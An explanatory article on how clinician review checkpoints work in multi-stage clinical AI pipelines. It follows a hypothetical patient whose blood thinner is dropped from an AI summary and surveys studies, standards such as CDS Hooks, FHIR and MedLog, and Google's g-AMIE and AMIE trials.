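# Clinician checkpoints in staged clinical AI: how they work and how their corrections train the next model

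## Clinical AI pipelines and the points where a clinician must decide

A clinical AI pipeline is a series of software stages that takes a patient's case from the raw medical record towards a decision about care. Each stage passes its output to the next. Many pipelines now use large language models, programs that generate text in response to text, for some or all of their stages. Some pipelines pause between stages at a checkpoint, where a clinician reviews the latest output and decides whether it may go to the next stage. Researchers usually classify this as "human-in-the-loop AI", which *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Olawade, Plabon and colleagues, 2026) defines by the clinician's power to validate, refine or override a recommendation at critical decision points.

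### A patient whose blood thinner goes missing

Suppose a hypothetical outpatient clinic uses a four-stage pipeline. Stage one, the only stage that reads the patient's record, condenses it into a history summary. Stage two turns the summary into a list of possible diagnoses, and stage three writes a management plan with tests, drugs and follow-up. Stage four drafts a message to the patient and the orders needed to carry out the plan.

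The patient is a 74-year-old woman with a swollen, painful knee, who also mentions that she has been tired lately. She has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can let clots form in the heart, and a cardiologist at another hospital prescribed apixaban, a blood thinner, to protect her from a stroke. The cardiologist's letter names the drug, but nobody added it to the clinic's medication list. Stage one reduces the letter to "under cardiology follow-up, stable".

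The omission carries through to the later stages. Stage two puts osteoarthritis at the top of its list of possible diagnoses and attributes the tiredness to poor sleep. The list leaves out bleeding into the joint and a slow bleed from the gut, which should both be on it for a patient taking apixaban. Stage three proposes two weeks of naproxen, a common anti-inflammatory painkiller that markedly raises the risk of serious bleeding in someone on a blood thinner. Stage four produces a friendly message about taking the tablets with food, and a prescription ready to sign. The clinic's drug-interaction alert doesn't go off, because it checks the new prescription against a medication list that lacks apixaban. Her pharmacist may catch the interaction if she fills both prescriptions at the same pharmacy.

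Every output after the first is reasonable given its input. A doctor who read only the plan would find little wrong with it.

Errors of this kind are common. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) collected written comments from ten physicians on 147 AI summaries of real patients' notes. The physicians reported missing information 46 times and invented or erroneous information five times. One complained that a summary left out a patient's work-up for a kidney transplant, although one of the summarised notes listed it. The tool ran on a GPT-4 version from March 2023 that could take in only a few notes at once, so the counts are weak evidence about current models. But newer models still leave things out. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward-round records for poisoning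 patients and found an average of 1.45 omissions per record for GPT-5.1 and 1.62 for DeepSeek-V3.2, against 0.68 for physicians. Fabrications were about equally rare in all three groups.

However, GPT-4 omitted important information less often than practising clinicians did in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated British primary care records. A tired doctor writing the summary by hand might also have left out the apixaban.

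### How far an early error spreads

The more stages a pipeline has, the more likely it is that at least one goes wrong. As a rough estimate, if each stage is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, four stages will all be right about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes a ten-stage AI pipeline for reviews of medical literature, does the same calculation for ten stages and gets about 60%. It also warns that this overstates the problem, because people correct some errors along the way and some errors do no further damage.

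Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ASCENT*, tested the spread of errors more directly. They split medical exam cases into steps (history, examination, laboratory results and so on) and asked models for the suspected diagnoses at each step. They scored the answers by F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of named diagnoses that are right and recall R is the share of right diagnoses that the model names. A perfect score is 1. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best of the models they tested, scored 0.72 when given the correct diagnoses from earlier steps and 0.10 when given its own. It produced a wrong impression in 275 cases and did not recover at a later step in any of them.

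Only part of the drop to 0.10 can come from errors spreading from step to step. The score had already fallen by 0.52 at the first scored step, where there is no earlier diagnosis to mislead the model. When the researchers planted a single bad earlier diagnosis in an otherwise correct case, o3-mini's score fell by at most 0.05. The experiment is therefore better evidence that spreading errors lower the score than of how much they lower it. The clinic example is harsher in one respect, because each ASCENT step adds true new findings that could in principle expose a mistake, whereas nothing after stage one of the clinic's pipeline restores the missing apixaban.

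The effect of an error also depends on where it occurs. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026), a study of step-by-step reasoning about medical images inside a single model, found that a misperception at the start mostly ruined everything after it, while terminology errors at the end rarely did. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found harmful decisions, mostly omissions and premature diagnoses, in cases that ended with an acceptable final diagnosis, so a correct final answer doesn't prove that the earlier steps were safe.

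### What a reviewer can do at a checkpoint

Suppose the clinic puts a checkpoint after stage one. The pipeline halts, and a clinician, called the reviewer, opens the summary and makes a decision. The system records her decision as a validation, which can take four forms.

She can approve the summary, and the omission then passes into stage two under her approval. She can edit it by adding a line about apixaban, or reject it and send it back. She can also escalate it to someone better placed to decide, perhaps because the cardiologist's letter is two years old and she cannot tell whether the woman still takes the drug.

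A rejection with a comment such as "She takes apixaban, see the cardiology letter" specifies what the summary should have contained, so it counts as a correction, as the edit does. A bare rejection is a click on "reject" with no clinical reason or replacement text, which leaves the software to try again with no more information than before.

None of this helps unless the reviewer notices the gap, which is hard because nothing on the screen marks a missing line. Kahl and colleagues say of their own tool that omissions are harder to detect than invented content, and that physicians may need access to the source notes to check a summary. If a checkpoint shows only the summary, the reviewer is very unlikely to notice that the apixaban is missing.

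### When the review happens

The strictest mode is review before release, in which an output has no effect until a clinician approves it. The naproxen prescription, for example, stays in a queue until a clinician signs it. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of software that listens to a consultation and drafts the visit note, clinicians considered the tool safe provided that someone examined every note before submission.

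In retrospective review, outputs take effect before a clinician checks all or a sample of them. This suits outputs that are easy to undo. For example, reminders to book a blood test can go out overnight, and a nurse can read through the batch in the morning. It works badly for naproxen, because the woman may have taken her first tablets by morning.

Selective review sends only some outputs to a clinician, chosen by risk, by the model's uncertainty or at random. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) justifies this approach on the grounds that physicians' time, unlike computing time, can't easily be expanded. In that project, which checked the reference answers in a medical test set, software audited the answers and then recomputed them without access to the originals. Physicians ruled on the cases where the old and new answers differed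 most. In the clinic, the selection rule determines which errors a clinician has a chance to catch. A model that has dropped a drug from a summary may show no uncertainty, so a rule based on uncertainty could let the summary pass without review. A blunter rule, such as holding every new anti-inflammatory order for a patient over 70, would catch such an order however certain the model was.

A clinic also has to choose how many checkpoints to use. If the clinician reviews only the final output, she sees a polite message and a prescription that seems sensible. To find an error in the summary, she must work back through the plan and the diagnoses, then check the summary against the record. If she finds one, the three later stages must be redone. At a checkpoint after stage one, she has a narrower question to answer and can fix the error by changing one line. But four checkpoints mean four interruptions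 per patient, and after approving three tidy outputs she may approve the fourth because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little scrutiny. *meta-pipe* uses five mandatory human gates for ten stages. It describes the gates as a way to build trust and leaves open whether human review improves or worsens the pipeline's accuracy.

Medicine used all of these arrangements long before AI. Senior doctors co-sign trainees' orders, and pharmacists check prescriptions before dispensing them. In many hospitals, a trainee's overnight reading of a scan guides treatment until a consultant reviews it retrospectively in the morning, and departments audit samples of charts. Supervising a trainee differs from supervising a model, though, because a senior doctor can ask the trainee what the cardiologist's letter said. A trainee corrected for missing blood thinners will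 also probably look for them next time, while a model will keep making the same omission until somebody changes its instructions, its software or the model itself.

### Corrections as training material

The reviewers' decisions are also used to change the model. A model is a very large set of numbers that determine its output for a given input, and training adjusts those numbers. A program compares the model's output for an example with a target, changes the numbers slightly to bring the output closer to that target, and repeats this over a great many examples. In the simplest case, the target is an answer attached to the example in advance, called a label. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on a smaller, specialised collection of examples, for a model already trained on general material. In the clinic, the woman's record would be the input, and the summary with the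 apixaban line restored would be the label.

The ASCENT project shows the whole sequence on a small scale. Physicians reworked drafts from a small language model for 680 exam cases, and 97.7% of those drafts needed major edits. DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, drafted another 558 cases, and a physician and a medical student left 57.1% of those drafts unchanged. The researchers split the finished cases into individual steps, held some back for testing and fine-tuned two models on 2,773 of the steps. The smaller model's F1 rose from 0.40 to 0.50 and the larger one's from 0.43 to 0.54. Better drafts presumably explain most of why so many were left unchanged, but the edit counts alone cannot rule out that the reviewers were also more lenient.

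To use corrections this way, a system has to keep both the original output and the corrected version. In *Modeling Expert–AI Diagnostic Alignment via Immutable Inference Snapshots*, Panagoulias, Tsichrintzi and colleagues (2026) stored the AI's unaltered report next to the physician's validated one so that they could measure the difference. They tested this on 21 dermatology cases, which is enough to demonstrate the method but little else.

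### Three expectations that pull against each other

Hospitals and developers therefore expect the same click to stop errors before later stages build on them, to identify a named person who can answer for the decision if the patient is harmed, and to supply expert-labelled data, which is expensive to commission separately. The legal duties of oversight rely on there being such a person.

A quick approval serves the second purpose but can damage the other two. If the reviewer approves the summary without opening the cardiology letter, the clinic has its signature, but the woman gets naproxen and the summary, which omits apixaban, enters the training set as a good example. Kahl and colleagues saw a mild version of this. The vendor's feedback form required a positive or negative rating, and physicians rated some summaries positive but criticized them in the comment box. Training on the ratings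 alone would have lost that criticism.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 clinic notes and evaluated 356 of them for errors. According to the summary in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of AI in hospital paperwork, 18% of the evaluated notes (about 64) had omissions, and 5.3% (about 19) had an error that could have led to serious or imminent harm if nobody corrected it. If the physicians had simply approved every note, any training data built from those approvals would have labeled these flawed notes as correct.

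Thorough review avoids this but takes time. Clinicians in the British summary study took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds to read a patient's record, and the standard appointment there lasts ten minutes. A reviewer who checks each AI summary against the full record loses the time the summary was supposed to save. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies that measured time and found no overall saving. Clinicians with a language model took 0.4 minutes longer on average, with a confidence interval from about four minutes faster to five minutes slower. Three studies are too few to settle whether language models save time, and the interval is wide enough to include either a useful saving or a real burden.

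### How little of the evidence reaches the patient

Little research has tested whether checkpoints make patients safer. The broadest recent survey, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), screened 17,463 records and kept 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. About 86% reported positive findings, but the reviewers warn against treating this as a measure of clinical benefit, because most studies measured task performance (accuracy, reading time, user acceptance), often in controlled settings. Four of the 26 studies on treatment decisions, where patient outcomes would matter most, used those outcomes to define success.

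Other reviews reach different conclusions. Olawade and colleagues conclude that human-in-the-loop systems outperform both clinicians alone and AI alone, but their narrative review did not standardise data extraction or pool results, so it cannot support such a strong claim. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) found mixed results across 45 studies of AI decision support. Wang and colleagues report that clinicians working with a model did not always outperform the model alone.

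Of the studies Strong and colleagues reviewed, the closest to the clinic's pipeline are the 11 in which AI drafted administrative or clinical documents for a human to check and sign. Four of those measured output quality against a known right answer, and three measured time objectively. The four treatment studies with patient outcomes covered an asthma decision aid, a sepsis alert, software that measures coronary arteries, and augmented-reality planning for tumour surgery. As the review describes them, none had a series of stages with a clinician deciding between them.

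## How a pipeline pauses, records the decision and resumes

Software that has to wait for a person usually tracks its position with a state machine, which is a fixed list of the states a piece of work can be in and the events that move it from one to another. At a checkpoint, the piece of work is one stage's output. The software refuses any event that the list doesn't allow in the current state, such as approval of a summary that nobody has opened. Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, propose this structure for osteoporosis care. They argue that a language model left to choose its own next step could take unstable paths and make it unclear who is accountable.

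The clinic's pipeline could manage with five states:

| State | Event | Next state | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | The stage finishes | Held | Saves the output and everything used to make it |
| Held | A reviewer opens the output | In review | Checks the patient's record for newer data |
| In review | She approves | Released | Passes the output to the next stage |
| In review | She edits | Released | Keeps both versions and passes on the edited one |
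| In review | She rejects | Running, or stopped after a second rejection | Reruns the stage with her comment, if she left one |
| In review | She escalates | Held | Moves the output to another clinician's queue |
| Held or in review | A relevant new result arrives | Running | Marks the output out of date and reruns the stage |
| Held | The deadline passes | Held, then stopped | Alerts a second reviewer, then returns the case to ordinary care |
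| Released | A reviewer reopens the output | In review | Suspends every later output that depends on it |

The limit on rejections matters most when clinicians reject a draft without giving a reason, because a rerun may well repeat the same omission in different words. To make edits, clinicians need a screen with an editable draft, such as the one in Google's research system g-AMIE.

### Saving the work

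The reviewer may open the summary hours after stage one finishes, and the server may have restarted by then. The software therefore has to save the summary, the inputs that produced it and the current place in the pipeline to a database, then resume from that record. It shouldn't regenerate the summary when it resumes, because the reviewer could then approve one text while stage two received another.

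A language model can give different answers when it is asked the same question again. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) logged a language model's answers to questions about patients' notes for sepsis quality reports in San Diego. Repeated runs agreed completely for 83.6% of the patient-question pairs, so about one pair in six got at least one conflicting answer.

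An approval should identify the exact version it covers. The software can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes, and release an output only if its hash matches that of the version on the reviewer's screen. The software must also handle duplicate messages. *CDS Hooks*, a standard from the international health-data body HL7, lets a hospital's records system request advice from outside software. HL7 warns that the outside software may receive feedback on the same advice several times. A pipeline that treated each copy as a new approval could send the same prescription twice.

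### Permission to read but not to write

An approval button offers no protection if the software behind it can write to the record without approval. A safer design gives the AI stages read-only access and lets a separate program send orders only after it finds a recorded approval.

CDS Hooks can support the first half of this. The records system gives the advice service a temporary access token with a list of permitted actions. The example token in the standard lets the service read patient details and observations, and expires after 300 seconds. A token can't exceed the current user's permissions, but that user is often a doctor who is allowed to prescribe, so the clinic still has to omit write access from the list.

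The same standard also lets a service return "system actions", which are changes the records system may apply to the record without showing them to anyone. The records system can reject these actions, and a clinic that relies on checkpoints should configure it to do so.

A convenient place to pause an order is when the clinician is ready to sign it. Health Samurai's *CDS Hooks API*, a vendor's documentation, describes a call to the advice service that fires at that point, while the order is still a draft. The naproxen prescription could wait there. Xu and colleagues limit the AI more strictly, letting their treatment-planning component suggest a class of medication but not place an order or adjust a dose.

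However, CDS Hooks can't store the state of a paused pipeline. HL7 expects a service to respond in about half a second, and the exchange then ends, except for feedback. A pipeline that waits hours needs to store its own state and get a new token when it resumes.

### Edits and new results

Each output should record the version numbers of the earlier outputs it was built from. If a reviewer changes the summary, the software can then find everything built on the old version and mark it invalid. Approvals of those outputs lapse too. For example, if the reviewer adds a blood thinner missing from the summary, any clinician who had already approved the management plan did so for a patient who apparently took none.

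Rerunning every stage that depends on the corrected summary is slower but much safer than rerunning stage two and stopping if the list of diagnoses stays the same. If stage three also receives the summary, as it should when it prescribes, the corrected line could rule out naproxen without changing the diagnoses.

Invalidation works only on drafts. If the message has already reached the patient, somebody has to phone her and cancel the prescription, so the software must also keep a list of what has left the pipeline.

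A new result can similarly make a summary out of date while it waits in the queue, even though nobody has edited it. For example, the laboratory might report a low haemoglobin, a possible sign of bleeding. HL7 lists decisions based on outdated data among the safety risks of CDS Hooks and recommends that new advice replace the old, but it is still asking implementers how to balance this against performance.

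Restarting the pipeline for every new result would be impractical for a hospital inpatient, whose results arrive all day. Xu and colleagues want the pathway's rules to set in advance how long each output stays valid and which outputs may replace others. The clinic might restart stage one for a new drug, blood count or kidney test, and show the reviewer any other new information without restarting.

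A patient's risk score can also fall because the data are old. In an intensive care unit in Bern, Noori and colleagues logged the predictions of a model for circulatory failure. Among patients who deteriorated within eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last laboratory measurement was under two hours old and 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. The researchers think the model partly uses a recent test as a sign that clinicians are worried. A doctor could easily mistake the falling score for recovery, which is a good reason to show the age of the data beside any output in a queue.

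### When nobody answers

A pipeline should never treat a clinician's lack of response as approval. Under CDS Hooks, the records system sends no feedback when a clinician ignores a piece of advice, partly because she may return to it later. The advice service therefore receives nothing to show whether she missed the advice or is still considering it.

The pipeline needs its own timer. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the pipeline can alert a second reviewer, and if that person doesn't respond either, a doctor can write the plan without the AI. The right deadline depends on the patient. Someone with a sore knee can probably wait until the afternoon, but a few hours' delay in treating sepsis may do more harm than an imperfect plan.

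### What the validation record must contain

Panagoulias and colleagues say that many systems overwrite the AI's original answer when a physician finalises it. In their dermatology study, the AI's report (R₀) stayed frozen, and the physician could keep, remove, refine or add diagnoses to produce R₁.

The leading diagnosis was identical in 15 of the 21 cases (71.4%). The paper also reports 100% "comprehensive concordance", but a case counts as concordant if any diagnosis in R₀ resembles any diagnosis in R₁. If the AI put a harmless mole first and the physician put melanoma first, the case would still count if both lists shared some other diagnosis.

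Twenty-one cases are too few to estimate either figure precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the perfect score starts at 83.9%, so the data are compatible with complete disagreement in one case out of seven. For the 71.4%, a standard calculation (the Wilson interval) gives a range from about 50% to 86%. One physician kept the AI's leading diagnosis in 13 of 16 cases and the other in two of five. Because only one physician reviewed each case, we can't tell whether this gap reflects differences between the doctors or between their patients. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of report pairs analysed, giving both 19 and 21.

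The main difficulty is that the physicians made R₁ by editing R₀, and a larger sample wouldn't fix this. R₁ is an anchored label, meaning one from someone who had already seen the AI's answer. High agreement could mean that the AI was right or that the physician deferred to it.

A usable validation record therefore holds at least these fields:

- the input the model received, and the documents the reviewer opened
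- the model and prompt version
- the original output and any edited output
- the decision and the reason for it
- the reviewer's identity and the time she spent
- whether she saw the AI's answer before forming her own

### Restoring the apixaban

Suppose the clinic has one checkpoint after stage one and another after stage four, where a clinician signs the prescription. At 9:10 the reviewer approves the summary after a glance. At 11:40 she reaches the naproxen prescription and wonders why a patient with a heart condition has no heart drugs listed. She opens the cardiology letter, phones the patient, and returns to the summary to add the missing line. The log now holds two validations of the same output:

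| Field | 9:10 | 11:40 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Approval | Edit |
| Input to the model | Full record as of 9:02 | Same |
| Documents the reviewer opened | Summary only | Summary, prescription, cardiology letter |
| Model and prompt version | Summary model 4.1, prompt 12 | Same |
| Original output | "Under cardiology follow-up, stable" | Same |
| Edited output | None | "Atrial fibrillation, takes apixaban" |
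| Reason | None | Blood thinner missing; patient confirms she takes it |
| Reviewer | Dr Shah | Dr Shah |
| Time spent | 12 seconds | 6 minutes |
| AI's answer visible first | Yes | Yes |

The log keeps the original approval after the edit. If it kept only the final version, an auditor would conclude that the first review had caught the omission, and nobody would learn that the reviewer had missed it after looking only at the summary for 12 seconds.

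Stages two, three and four must run again. Stage two should now consider bleeding into the joint and a slow bleed from the gut, stage three should drop the naproxen, and stage four has to draft a new message and new orders. Dr Shah then has to review the new prescription, because her earlier approvals don't cover it.

### Where existing standards keep these fields

A CDS Hooks feedback message records which piece of advice it concerns, whether the clinician accepted or overrode it, and when. For an override, it can also include a reason from a list and a free-text comment. It has no outcome for an edit, so if a doctor accepts a suggested drug and then halves the dose, the message still records an acceptance. Strickland (2021), in *AcceptedSuggestion Enhancement Request*, asked for an optional field describing the follow-up a clinician actually chose, but version 2.0.1 of the standard still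 includes only the accepted suggestion's identifier. A clinic can add its own fields if both sides agree on them in advance.

FHIR, HL7's format for exchanging health records, divides a record into items called resources, such as a prescription or a test result. Two resource types suit recording validations. Provenance describes how another resource came about, and AuditEvent logs an action, such as Dr Shah opening the cardiology letter. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* guide requires a label on every resource that AI has influenced. A fuller Provenance entry can name the model, its input and its output, and the guide has a place for human review under "oversight".

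The guide requires the label but often doesn't require the Provenance entry. A pharmacy could therefore receive the naproxen order with a label showing that AI was involved but nothing to show whether anyone had checked it. The guide is also new, and its working version still changes regularly. *Healthcare AI Transparency ballot* (2025) announced the guide's first vote and a technical test for January 2026.

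DICOM, the standard for medical images, is clearer about responsibility. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2026a* (2026) classifies a structured report as either unverified or verified, and a verified report must be complete and name a person accountable for its content. If several versions exist, the most recently verified version marked as final takes precedence. These fields record who signed the report and when, but not what the signer changed or why.

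MedLog, the protocol that Noori and colleagues propose, covers more of the list. It creates one record each time a model runs, with nine fields: header, model, user, target (usually the patient), inputs, internal artifacts such as retrieved documents, outputs, outcomes and feedback. The first message goes to the log when the model starts, so a record exists even if the model then crashes. Later messages can add to the same record, for example to report a correction two hours later or a bleed two weeks later.

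MedLog's optional identifiers link the records of a multi-stage run, and the clinic could use them to find every output derived from the faulty summary. But MedLog has no dedicated field for the edited text, the time spent or whether the reviewer saw the AI's answer first. Its "user" field records whoever or whatever called the model. In the clinic that is the pipeline, so Dr Shah's name would have to go in the feedback field. Noori and colleagues show how the records map onto existing standards, including AuditEvent.

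Four test deployments of MedLog produced about 3.1 million records, most of them from a model in New York that predicts missed appointments. The results show that detailed logging is feasible at scale, but they provide little evidence about approvals between stages.

The closest case is a small study of tetanus patients in Vietnam, where clinicians commented on 1,105 of 3,406 alerts. For one patient, the clinician dismissed or marked as uncertain five alerts less than six hours before the illness reached its most severe grade. If only those immediate responses had been logged, the alerts would have looked like false alarms.

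A full log is also a second collection of sensitive patient data. To limit this, MedLog allows references in place of copies, and the Bern records pointed to cells in the hospital's database. But a reference has to lead to the value the reviewer saw. If somebody adds apixaban to the clinic's medication list next week, a pointer to the current list would wrongly suggest that the reviewer had seen the drug there.

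### How far anyone has tested these designs

Clinical Harness, the architecture from Xu and colleagues, combines most of these controls. Before a component runs, safety gates check the input and the model's confidence, apply hard clinical rules and block any use outside the component's registered purpose. For instance, a bone-density tool would not run on a CT scan whose settings fall outside its validated range. High-risk decisions also need a clinician's confirmation. Every gate must have a defined trigger, response, owner and log entry.

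The audit log is append-only, so users can add entries but not alter old ones. It stores the user's identity, hashes of the inputs, software and rule versions, outputs, gate events, clinicians' actions, times and patient outcomes. A component that is repeatedly overridden can be restricted or suspended.

Nobody has tested this system on patients. Xu and colleagues call their nine-part osteoporosis example an architectural specification, and they produced no data or code for the article. They propose validating each part first, then running the whole system silently alongside normal care to see which gates fire and where its outputs differ from clinicians' decisions. They acknowledge that a gate can work as designed and still fail because it adds too many alerts.

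*Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline−based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board* (Ivashchuk and Hovornyan, 2026) reports the use of a simpler gate in a three-stage pipeline for cancer treatment recommendations. Software converts the guideline, the patient's data and the doctor's question into structured form, a language model drafts a recommendation, and the same model then scores how well the draft fits the guideline and the patient. If the score is below 80%, or the model finds a critical safety problem, the doctor gets an error message and must revise the case and run it again. The gate is automatic and no clinician approves anything between the stages, so it is not a checkpoint in the sense used here.

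The study covered 728 cases. When a tumour board (a panel of cancer specialists) worked with the AI, 14.7% of patients had their diagnosis or treatment plan changed within six months, compared with 28.1% when the board worked alone. In the combined group, the board discussed a case again if it disagreed with the AI, which may explain some of the difference. The paper describes no random assignment and doesn't report how often the gate blocked a recommendation, so the gate's own effect is unknown.

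Even the model version is uncertain. The paper names GPT-5.1 Thinking, which OpenAI released in November 2025, but the collection of tumour-board reports ended on 1 October. Either the advice for at least some patients came from another model, or somebody reran the cases later. A version field in each patient's record would have shown which.

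## Two designs in detail: outpatient intake and radiotherapy planning

Google's g-AMIE interviews the patient, writes a clinical note and drafts a message before a physician sees any of this work. In radiotherapy, clinicians normally approve the outlines of the patient's organs before anyone plans a dose, and they did so long before AI could draw the outlines. A clinic building a staged AI pipeline could borrow from either design.

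### An interview that withholds advice

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google research system that interviews patients by text chat. In July 2025 Google presented g-AMIE, a version with "guardrails" that takes the patient's history but leaves every diagnosis and treatment decision to a physician. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe its three agents in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. Each agent is a language-model program with its own instructions, and all three run on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

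The dialogue agent first asks about the main complaint, other symptoms and medical history, and updates a running summary before each reply. Once it has enough for a provisional list of diagnoses, or reaches a limit on the number of turns, it asks narrower questions to tell the diagnoses apart. At the end it gives the patient its summary to correct and explains that a physician will see the transcript.

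The guardrail agent checks each reply for banned individualised medical advice before the patient sees it. The ban covers any diagnosis specific to the patient and any recommendation for managing her condition, including drugs, tests, referrals and lifestyle changes. If a draft contains such advice, the agent rewrites it, up to three times per turn. The researchers used a separate agent for this because a dialogue model tuned to be helpful may break its own instructions when a worried patient presses for an answer. The boundary of what counts as advice is still blurry. In one consultation, g-AMIE said that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful, which is arguably a small piece of management advice.

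After the chat, the note-writing agent drafts a SOAP note and then a message to the patient. SOAP is a standard format with four parts: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and examination findings), assessment (likely diagnoses) and plan. The agent writes the parts in that order, so an omission from the subjective part can distort the assessment. In one case the agent left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then wrote that an inflamed gallbladder was less likely.

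The physician reviews everything on one screen, the "clinician cockpit", which the researchers designed with ten outpatient physicians. The transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. She can edit any part of the note and the message, but not the transcript. Then she either signs the message, which releases it to the patient, or chooses a standard message that asks for a follow-up consultation.

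Showing the transcript beside the note partly solves the problem of the missing blood thinner. If the woman with the swollen knee mentioned apixaban in the chat but g-AMIE left it out of the note, the physician could still find it in the transcript. The transcript wouldn't help if she forgot to mention the drug, because g-AMIE writes its note from the conversation and not from her medical record.

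### Sixty simulated consultations

Vedadi and colleagues tested the design on 60 invented cases, with actors playing the patients. Each case went to g-AMIE and to two control groups of clinicians, who also took the history by text chat and had to withhold advice. One group was 20 early-career primary care physicians with a median of 4.5 years' experience. The other was ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the notes and messages in the cockpit without knowing who or what had written them, and 19 independent physicians rated the results.

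The overseeing physicians accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 cases (93.3%). They accepted messages from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants at the same rate, and those from the early-career physicians in 80% of cases. Across all three groups, they found a clinically significant reason to edit 40% of the sections they reviewed. They found such reasons most often in the plan, where the rate for g-AMIE was 50%.

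The independent raters were much less satisfied than the acceptance rate suggests. They judged the overseer's decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In 43.3% they thought the overseer had not edited the message appropriately, and in the remaining 6.7% they found too little information to decide.

Editing also did not reliably improve the output. It improved the diagnoses in four of g-AMIE's 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Some of that may be regression to the mean, because g-AMIE's diagnoses started out better than those of the control groups, which tended to improve with editing. The overseers and raters may also have had different readers in mind, since some overseers edited notes to suit billing. The overseers did consistently correct invented details, and the ratings may not have captured this well. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that all 56 signed messages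 were correct.

The time saving is also uncertain. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation, but no physician in this trial carried out a full consultation. The consultation time comes from an earlier AMIE study with different physicians and a different selection of cases. Typing to a patient is probably slower than talking, so the saving over an ordinary appointment could be smaller. The simulation also left out follow-up consultations, because it ended with the overseer's decision. If the four cases without an accepted message each needed a full text consultation, the saving would fall from 40% to about 33%.

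Reviewers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on those from the human groups, probably because its notes were much longer. In interviews they described the task as demanding.

Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the trial doesn't reproduce any real clinical workflow. The clinicians had no training in taking a history while withholding advice, so the comparison probably underestimates them. Overseers had no training in the review task either, and couldn't contact the patient directly to resolve doubts. A single rater judged whether each conversation contained forbidden advice, although three raters who labelled 100 earlier dialogues had agreed only 80% of the time.

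### Real patients under live supervision

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE at a primary care clinic at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. The study used newer Gemini 2.5 models and dropped g-AMIE's central restriction, so AMIE told patients which diagnoses were possible and suggested discussing them with their clinician.

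For safety, a supervising physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen, with instructions to stop it if they saw a risk of harm or serious distress, or if the patient asked to end it. The supervisors also spoke to each patient afterwards to correct any errors. They stopped none of the 100 conversations, but that result is still compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3.6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The clinic had screened out emergencies, pregnancies and mental health complaints, which are some of the cases most likely to need a stop.

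The supervisors sometimes intervened in smaller ways. Brodeur and colleagues' preprint mentions three remarks to patients, one of which corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. The later article in The Lancet apparently includes more interventions, with one hallucination and clinical clarifications in five cases, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*.

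This arrangement can't save physician time during the interview, because a physician has to be present throughout. It is also a different safeguard from g-AMIE's delayed sign-off, so the study isn't evidence of how well that sign-off would work with real patients.

The intake study does show how easily clinicians skip a review when the next step doesn't depend on it. The clinic emailed the transcript and a summary to whoever was due to see the patient, and the appointment went ahead whether or not that clinician had read them. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 completed appointments. In 16 of those they hadn't had a chance to look at either document, so we know of only 44 appointments in which the clinician looked at at least one. In 33 of these the clinician found the preparation helpful, and in 25 the clinician thought it might have changed what they did. Some disliked receiving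 the material outside their usual preparation time because they ended up reviewing the same patient more than once.

In the study, AMIE listed the final diagnosis in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. It became more confident as each conversation went on, but its confidence was unrelated to whether its diagnoses were right. Sending a physician only the cases where AMIE is uncertain would therefore not reliably catch its errors.

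Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced a stronger test in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. This randomised trial with Included Health, a US healthcare provider, will compare Google's AI with standard virtual care. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the trial as ongoing. The video version of AMIE that Palepu (2026) presented in August 2026 has so far been used only in simulated consultations.

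### Why radiotherapy approves the outlines first

Radiotherapy destroys tumours with beams of radiation, and the dose has to be high in the tumour and low in the organs around it. Early planners worked from skin marks and two-dimensional images. According to *Synthesizing Efficiency Tools in Radiotherapy to Increase Patient Flow*, CT scanning then required oncologists to outline the tumour and nearby organs, which took more of their time.

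A conventional treatment now passes through several approvals. An oncologist approves the outlines. A planner chooses beams that deliver the prescribed dose within each organ's limits, and the oncologist approves the dose plan. A medical physicist checks the calculation and the machine settings before treatment starts.

The early approval matters because the planner takes the outlines as given. If an outline leaves out part of the bladder, the planning software won't try to limit the dose to the missing part, and the reported bladder dose may look fine because it covers only the part inside the outline. This is the same kind of problem as the naproxen prescription.

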